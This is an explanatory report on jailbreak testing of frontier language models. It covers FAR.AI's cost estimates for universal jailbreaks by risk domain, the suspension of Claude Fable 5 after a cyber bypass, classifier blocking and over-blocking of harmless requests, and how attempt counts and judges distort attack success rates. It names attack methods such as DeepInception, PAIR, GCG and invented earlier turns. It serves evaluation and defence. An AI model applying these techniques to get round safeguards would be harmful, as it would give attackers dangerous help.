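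Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, discussed the test's limits in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* He expects a determined expert to need weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems, but FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, a system that survived the July test.

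FAR.AI's test also included no harmless requests, whereas Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports both scores.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but it seems not to have published a later edition by early December 2026, so the July ranking may already be out of date. The security company F5 placed Grok 4.5 last among the models it added to its own index in August, but F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later ranked Grok 4.7 third.

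### Did the model refuse, or did a classifier block it?

Timm and colleagues separated the two only for harmful requests sent without a jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each API rejected before the model wrote anything, averaged over both kinds of request. It also shows the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak on the two weaker systems.

| Domain | Fable 5 blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked | Gemini cost | Grok 4.5 blocked | Grok cost |
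|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100 | 90 | 99 | none found | 82 | none found |
| Chemical | 100 | 1 | 1 | $307 | 39 | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100 | 11 | 0 | $393 | 6 | $136 |
| Explosives | 100 | 8 | 0 | $316 | 0 | $164 |
| Cyber | 100 | 88 | 0 | $581 | 0 | $206 |

Biology is the only domain where Gemini's and Grok's APIs blocked most plain requests, and the only one where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either. This suggests classifiers account for much of the protection there, but the developers may also have trained their models more thoroughly on biology. Gleave says that companies started with biology, and that the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer there than in chemistry.

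Blocks on plain requests can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's API let through nearly all the chemical requests, as Gemini's did, yet no attack on Sol became universal. The difference may be due to Sol's training, or to a classifier that checks the answers or reacts to the wording of jailbreaks. The plain requests sent to Fable 5 never reached the model, so we can't tell from them what it would have refused by itself.

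### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 had already been the subject of a dispute over what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model through an export control directive. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

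The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that, as far as the company then understood, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

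This request is dual-use. A programmer has to find a flaw to fix it, and may write a small exploit to test the repair, but an attacker can use the same answer against anyone who hasn't installed the repair. Gleave similarly says that writing malicious software that hides deep in an operating system isn't very different from writing an ordinary device driver.

The government's directive cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's claim to have jailbroken Fable's cybersecurity capabilities alarmed the administration. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The quoted statement doesn't explain why the bypass had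 justified the order.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, and that nearly all new releases would halt if everyone had to withdraw models over such findings. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law. The technology publication Techzine also called the bypass minor and the response excessive, though it admitted knowing little about the specifics.

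#### Did weaker models give the same help?

Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum's later draft for rating jailbreaks relies on the same comparison with existing tools.

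If the comparison is right, the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new. The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique, because less capable models can match a stronger one on easy flaws, and a government needs to know what the same request would obtain on harder code. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but settling that would require trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos can find.

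#### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Changing the classifier took less than three weeks, and approved Mythos users could still use the underlying model without the same restrictions.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so the classifier may simply be stricter. The 99% figure applies to only one known technique.

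Some of the strictness is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who narrowly evades them still gets nothing dangerous. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Users whose requests are blocked get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, which reduces the disruption but doesn't eliminate it. Gleave says he was switched to Opus when he asked Fable how sake is fermented. He thinks wide margins can work for biology but not for cybersecurity, where harmful and ordinary programming are too similar and coding tools bring in much of the revenue.

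### Tests by governments and developers

Before Fable's release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's bypass doesn't contradict this, because a system can resist universal jailbreaks and still have many narrow weaknesses.

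During the suspension, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so a favourable verdict on the old safeguards would weaken the case for those controls. But Anthropic has an interest in reporting a favourable verdict, because the test was of its own safeguards.

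UK AISI has had more success against earlier systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies, describes two years of work with most of the leading developers, including tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. His team found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, although finding them took increasing effort. ChatGPT Agent had several layers of safeguards, so the result for that system probably applies to classifiers as well as training.

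Davies also reports that models' scores on capability benchmarks explain only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks (*R*² = 0.097). He attributes improvements in resistance to investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest systems' robustness to more than a year of work on layered defences. The biological universal jailbreaks found on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as weak or weaker in the other four domains, as one would expect if its developer had strengthened one domain at a time.

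A newer model can also become easier to jailbreak. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with a model, which says that OpenAI adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The change to refusal boundaries suggests that the weakness was at least partly in the model's own behaviour. OpenAI can test a model with or without its classifiers, but an outsider testing only the finished product might have missed the weakness, because of the adjustment or because a classifier blocked the same attacks.

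### What only the developer can see

Outside testers can measure the effect of conversation history better than that of safety training or classifiers, because an API caller controls most of the history. FAR.AI's techniques include invented earlier turns and fixed follow-ups, and it combined techniques at random, so it can compare attacks with and without each one. But its public charts number the techniques instead of naming them, so readers can't tell how much those turns contributed. Timm and colleagues also write that, apart from the follow-ups, they sent each attack as a single user message, so it is unclear how the API received the invented turns.

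Separating the effects of safety training from those of classifiers is harder. An API may report that a classifier acted, but not what the model would have answered otherwise. The developer can rerun the same prompts without the classifiers, and can use the classifiers' scores to see how narrowly an attack failed. Outsiders can make a similar comparison only if the developer gives them a less protected version, as Anthropic does for approved users of Mythos 5. Even then, they can't measure how many harmless requests the classifiers block in ordinary traffic.

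Outsiders also can't see most account monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and relies on monitoring to shut down the successful ones. FAR.AI's cost estimates include only the price of the requests, not the accounts an attacker might lose while sending them. Gleave doubts that lost accounts would add much to the cost, because resellers make it cheap to replace a banned account.

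## How far can an attack result be generalised?

FAR.AI tested four systems in July 2026 with one collection of techniques and one automated judge. Its results may not hold for a later version or another product, because the differences often matter. Even two tests of the same attack on the same model can produce very different success rates if they allow different numbers of attempts or count different answers as successes.

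### More attempts, higher rates

An attack success rate usually counts requests, not replies. A request counts as a success if any attempt at it gets an answer that the judge accepts. If each attempt independently works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works on about 1% of attempts. The chance that it works at least once rises to about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 400. Testers could therefore correctly report that the attack almost never works or that it almost always does, depending on how many attempts they made.

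This formula can't convert a published average from one number of attempts to another, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose the attack works 2% of the time on half the requests and never on the rest. The average for one attempt is still 1%, but 90 attempts per request succeed on only 42% of requests, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepInception, which hides the request in a nested story, on Vicuna-7B. It succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each and on 66% with five. If every request had had the same 32% chance per reply, five replies would have succeeded on about 85%. The lower result may mean that some requests were less likely to succeed than others, but with only 50 requests, chance may account for part of the gap between 66% and 85%.

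In the same experiment, the ranking of two attacks reversed when the limits on how many replies they could collect changed. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 64% to 32% when it could collect up to 25 replies per request and DeepInception only one. When each could collect up to five, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

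Repeating a harmful request can succeed even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama-2-7b 100 times each, using the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running open models. In the main test, with one reply per request, none succeeded. After 100 replies, half had succeeded at least once, according to a language model acting as judge. An attack that gets many attempts should be compared with the plain request repeated just as often, so that successes due to repetition are not credited to the attack.

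An attack result also depends on how randomly the model chooses each token. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, found that small changes to this randomness setting can greatly alter how vulnerable a model is. They criticise evaluations that always take the most probable next token, since products usually choose among several. If the model chooses among ten tokens at each step, a 20-token reply can take 10²⁰ forms, far too many to check. As with FAR.AI's searches, failing to find a harmful reply doesn't prove that the model can't produce one.

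### What the judge accepts

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, with the same 50 requests for each, and scored the results with three judges. The keyword judge counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second judge is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is Qwen3-30B, a language model that scores whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives the average percentage success rates across the three models.

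| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| PAP (persuasive arguments) | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Invented examples of compliance | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

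The translation attack ranks first with two of the judges and last with the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those replies contain no refusal, but they don't help with the request either.

The classifier scores translation far higher than the language model does and DeepInception far lower, so it isn't simply stricter or more lenient. Part of the disagreement may arise because the classifier judged one selected reply per request, while the other two judges considered all the replies. PAP's first place in the last column also calls for some caution, because Qwen3-30B both wrote PAP's persuasive prompts and judged the answers, and nobody has checked its verdicts on these replies against independent human labels.

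If an attack really succeeds on a share *α* of requests, the judge will report

*t* · *α* + *f* · (1 − *α*)

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Both can differ between attacks, which is how a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose attack A really succeeds 40% of the time but gets its answers in code, so the judge accepts only 60% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Its reported rate is 27%. Attack B succeeds only 20% of the time but produces alarming text, and the judge accepts 90% of its successes and 30% of its failures. Its reported rate is 42%.

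### False successes and early stopping

Judge errors also accumulate over attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures, independently each time, would report success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if the attack never worked. By the same formula, an error rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce the 50% success rate they measured after 100 repetitions. When they read the replies themselves, they put the real figure at about 42%, so most of those successes were probably genuine, but they describe this check as informal and subjective.

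Many attacks stop as soon as a judge accepts a reply, so the judge affects which replies are generated. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of really working, and the judge accepts every real success but also 5% of failures. With up to 50 attempts per request, the judge will report success on 99% of requests. A more careful judge that later rescores the replies at which the attack stopped will find real successes on only 51%. If the attack had continued after the false alarms, it would have really succeeded on 92%. Rescoring the saved replies corrects the original overestimate but can't recover the 92% figure, because the attempts that would have followed the false alarms were never made.

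### Judging against a reference answer

One remedy is to tell the judge what a complete answer would have to contain. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* gives the judge a reference for each request, containing keywords for the topic and the main points of a full answer. The judge then classifies each reply as a refusal, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. Only successful replies count towards the success rate.

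Five graduate students labelled the results of testing five attacks on four older models with 200 requests. On average across the 20 combinations of attack and model, the students counted 11% as successes, whereas a widely used GPT-4 judge counted 39%. The reference-based judge counted 10%, or 19% when run without the reference. The GPT-4 judge also ranked the attacks differently. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it scored CodeChameleon at 50% and TAP at 22.5%, while the students scored them at 6.5% and 10.5%.

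The reference clearly brings the judge's average closer to the graduate students' average, but the judge and the students could still be accepting different replies. A language model wrote the references, so they may omit a workable method, and a judge might then reject a correct answer that uses it. The students may also be unable to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

### When attacks make a model look safer

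*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* compares each model's answers to the same harmful prompts with and without an attack. The results cover eight open-weight models, 264 prompts and eleven single-message attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. This difference of 7.57 percentage points is the benchmark's "resilience gap".

The average gap of 7.57 points combines two very different groups of models. The three smallest had a gap of about 21 points, while the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero if each model counts equally. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. The average would have been a poor estimate for most of these eight models, so it may not predict the gap for a ninth.

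The benchmark's results can't show why a gap is negative. The model could be robust, but it might also have failed to understand the transformed prompt, or answered in a disguised form that the judge couldn't read. Or it might have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused without considering what the prompt asked for.

Models may have failed to understand some encoded prompts, which would reasonably explain some of the low success rates on them. Attacks that encode or perturb the text, or simply override instructions, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time on average, compared with 36% for role-play and templates. Failure to understand seems less likely to explain the negative gaps, since the models with those gaps are among the more capable ones tested.

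Sending harmless questions in the same format would help show why the model refused, as it would with ciphers. If the model refused those too, it would probably be reacting to the format rather than the harmful request. MLCommons says it may test these two kinds of refusal separately in future.

The judge's errors are a further problem. On a set of human-labelled responses to attacks, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't be used to correct the published figures, because they can't hold for the whole benchmark. If they did, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses under attack, even if all of them had been safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. The labelled set probably contained more borderline responses. Some of the 7.57 points may also be judge error if the judge makes more false alarms on attacked prompts than on plain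 ones.

MLCommons didn't choose its prompts or attacks at random either. It kept only prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 models, so the 11.08% isn't a rate for harmful prompts in general. It also chose each attack's settings by how well they worked on three models. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, was later among the eight tested, and MLCommons acknowledges that this may have inflated Qwen's gap.

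The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. MLCommons warns against reading the fall to 7.57 as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

### Crossing model, history and classifier

To find out how far a result depends on the rest of the system, a tester can try the parts in different combinations. The simplest design uses two models, with and without a prepared conversation history and with classifiers on and off, which makes eight configurations. The requests, the number of attempts and the judge stay the same in all of them. The success rates below are invented.

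| Classifiers | Model | No history | With history | Effect of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | A | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Off | B | 30% | 35% | +5 points |
| On | A | 5% | 8% | +3 points |
| On | B | 6% | 24% | +18 points |

Conversation history affects model A much more than model B when classifiers are off, but the reverse is true when they are on. A tester who had studied only the models without classifiers would therefore wrongly warn A's customer about long conversations instead of B's.

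A conversation history could make both models more compliant even though only B's answers reach the attacker. This could happen if the history leads A to answer in explicit detail, which the output classifier catches, and B to answer in milder terms, which the classifier misses.

The three-way interaction measures how much the classifiers change the difference between the models. Without classifiers, the effect of history is 30 − 5 = 25 points larger on A. With them, it is 3 − 18 = −15 points larger, or 15 points smaller. The interaction is

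(3 − 18) − (30 − 5) = −40 points

Calculating it model by model gives the same result. Classifiers reduce the effect of history by 27 points on A and increase it by 13 points on B, so the difference is −27 − 13 = −40 points.

Suppose a tester has measured seven of the eight configurations, all except B with history and classifiers, and assumes there is no three-way interaction. The tester would predict a success rate of −16% for the eighth, which is impossible. Using odds instead of percentages avoids impossible values, but the prediction is then about 2%, far below the true rate of 24%.

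Estimating such an interaction takes a lot of data, because the errors of all eight measurements add up. With 100 independent requests per configuration, the 95% margin of error here would be about ±21 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect an interaction of 40 points but not one of 10. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 430 requests per configuration, although using the same requests for all of them may reduce that number.

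The tester also has to decide whether to replay a fixed attack or let the attacker adapt to each configuration. Replaying the attack isolates the system's effect on it, while adapting shows what a determined attacker could achieve. The two methods may give different results, since a different safeguard worked best against each of the two attacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried on Vicuna.

### Predicting a configuration from similar ones

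Nobody can test every combination of model and system prompt. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) try to predict how vulnerable an untested system is from the vulnerability of systems that respond similarly. Their method needs only the models' replies, whereas Angell and colleagues compared the models' activations.

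It begins by sending the same prompts to every model and converting each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two models is

*D* = √( (1/*m*) Σⱼ ‖*μ*₁ⱼ − *μ*₂ⱼ‖² )

where *m* is the number of prompts and *μ*₁ⱼ and *μ*₂ⱼ are the models' average embeddings for prompt *j*. Helm and colleagues use these distances to place the models as points in an eight-dimensional space, then predict a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of the others. They combine this prediction with a small direct test:

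estimate = *α* · (success rate on the *m* prompts) + (1 − *α*) · (prediction from similar models)

The weight *α* averaged 11% with one prompt and 73% with 50, so the estimate relies more on the model's own results as they accumulate.

The tests covered 79 models and 2,622 prompts, most of them attacks. Helm and colleagues repeatedly set aside 29 models and tried to identify which were in the most vulnerable quarter. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.25 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The combined method scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50.

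Compared with counting successes on the same prompts, combining direct tests of the new model with data from similar models reduced the average error by 4.9 percentage points with five prompts, 2.2 with ten and only 0.2 with 50. Similar models are therefore mainly useful when hardly any direct testing is possible. Harmless prompts worked about as well as typical harmful ones for measuring similarity, so a first estimate may not require sending the new model anything dangerous.

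Helm and colleagues also tested 100 system prompts on one small model, Gemma 3 4B. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, although the model's weights stayed the same. A success rate reported for Gemma 3 4B without the system prompt could therefore be far from the rate in another application that uses the model. Predictions were less accurate across system prompts than across models, scoring 0.73 with ten prompts and 0.86 with 50.

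The method predicts an average over a fixed set of attacks, and two models with the same average can have quite different weak points. It can also fail when systems behave alike on the chosen prompts but differ in a safeguard that those prompts rarely trigger. For instance, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably answer harmless questions very similarly despite their different safeguards. Results would be even harder to predict for a system with a new kind of safeguard, because no earlier system would resemble it in the relevant way.

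The data also limit how far the results generalise. Helm and colleagues used only the last message of each multi-turn attack, so their predictions don't cover the effect of a full conversation. They counted a provider's block as a refusal, so the results don't separate the effects of safety training from those of classifiers. Most of their results also rely on a keyword judge, the kind that scored translation attacks at 96% in Nguyen and colleagues' study. A second judge ranked the 79 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates.

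### Success, breadth and harm

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how many other tasks the jailbreak would work on, or how much damage the answers could do. The Frontier Model Forum's draft framework of November 2026 rates these properties separately for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework gives four scores from 0 to 3.

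| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

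The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how much the other three scores can change it. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic might work on every attempt, but its capability gain is zero if criminals can already buy that service. A jailbreak that works on one attempt in 50 could be far more serious if it gets the model to produce an attack that no other tool can.

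Even a narrow jailbreak may matter in high-risk domains, as AI Frontiers points out. Anthropic argued that the bypass of Fable 5 was narrow and, separately, that weaker models gave the same help. If only the first claim were true, the bypass could still be dangerous. The second claim would do more to lower the rating on the Forum's scale.

The ratings also go out of date because they compare a jailbreak with existing tools. As other models improve, a jailbreak's capability gain can fall to zero even if the attack and its target stay the same. Anthropic had published a similar draft after Fable 5 returned, and Tom's Hardware reports that it also used a moving baseline.

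None of the four scores measures how many different models a jailbreak works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does include this, in a single score out of ten:

10 × (0.25 *V* + 0.15 *M* + 0.30 *R* + 0.30 *F*)

*V* and *M* are the shares of vendors and models affected, *R* is the share of subjects the attack can be adapted to, and *F* is the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, an attack affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80%, which gives a score of 6.95. An attack that affects every vendor and model but can't be adapted to another subject would get the same score with a fidelity of about 98%. The separate values are more useful to a defender than the total because they distinguish between these two attacks.

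### What a reusable result must state

Someone can apply a result to another system only if they know how that system differs from the one tested. The report of a test has to give at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its sampling settings and the date of the test |
| History | The system prompt, any earlier turns and who wrote them, and any truncation or summary |
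| Classifiers | Which were active, what they read, their thresholds and false-positive rates, and what followed a flag |
| Attempts | The maximum per request, the number of separate searches, and when the attacker stopped |
| Judge | The definition of success, the judge's version and threshold, and its error rates on similar replies |
| Attacker feedback | Whether the attacker received replies, judge scores or classifier decisions, and could revise the attack |

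Some of these are easy to add. For instance, Gray Swan's tracker gives the number of attempts in its results for prompt injection. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time "within 15 attacks". Without the last three words, a reader might take 2.3% as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That chance would be about 0.16% if the attempts were independent and equally likely to work.

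Descriptions of an attack can easily leave out the feedback the attacker received, because it isn't a property of the system. An attacker who sees the judge's score after each attempt can learn to raise the score without getting a more useful answer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend using a separate judge for the final verdict where possible. They also recommend keeping the outcome for each request and all the replies in order, so that others can apply a different judge or calculate the success rate for fewer attempts.

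Publishing all of this would give attackers working prompts and let developers train against the test. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and the models that make up its judge, so outsiders can't reproduce its figures, but it keeps the full records for authorised reviewers. Most items in the table, however, can be reported without disclosing the attack. For example, a tester can state that the attacker had 20 attempts per request, saw only the model's replies and faced an output classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate.
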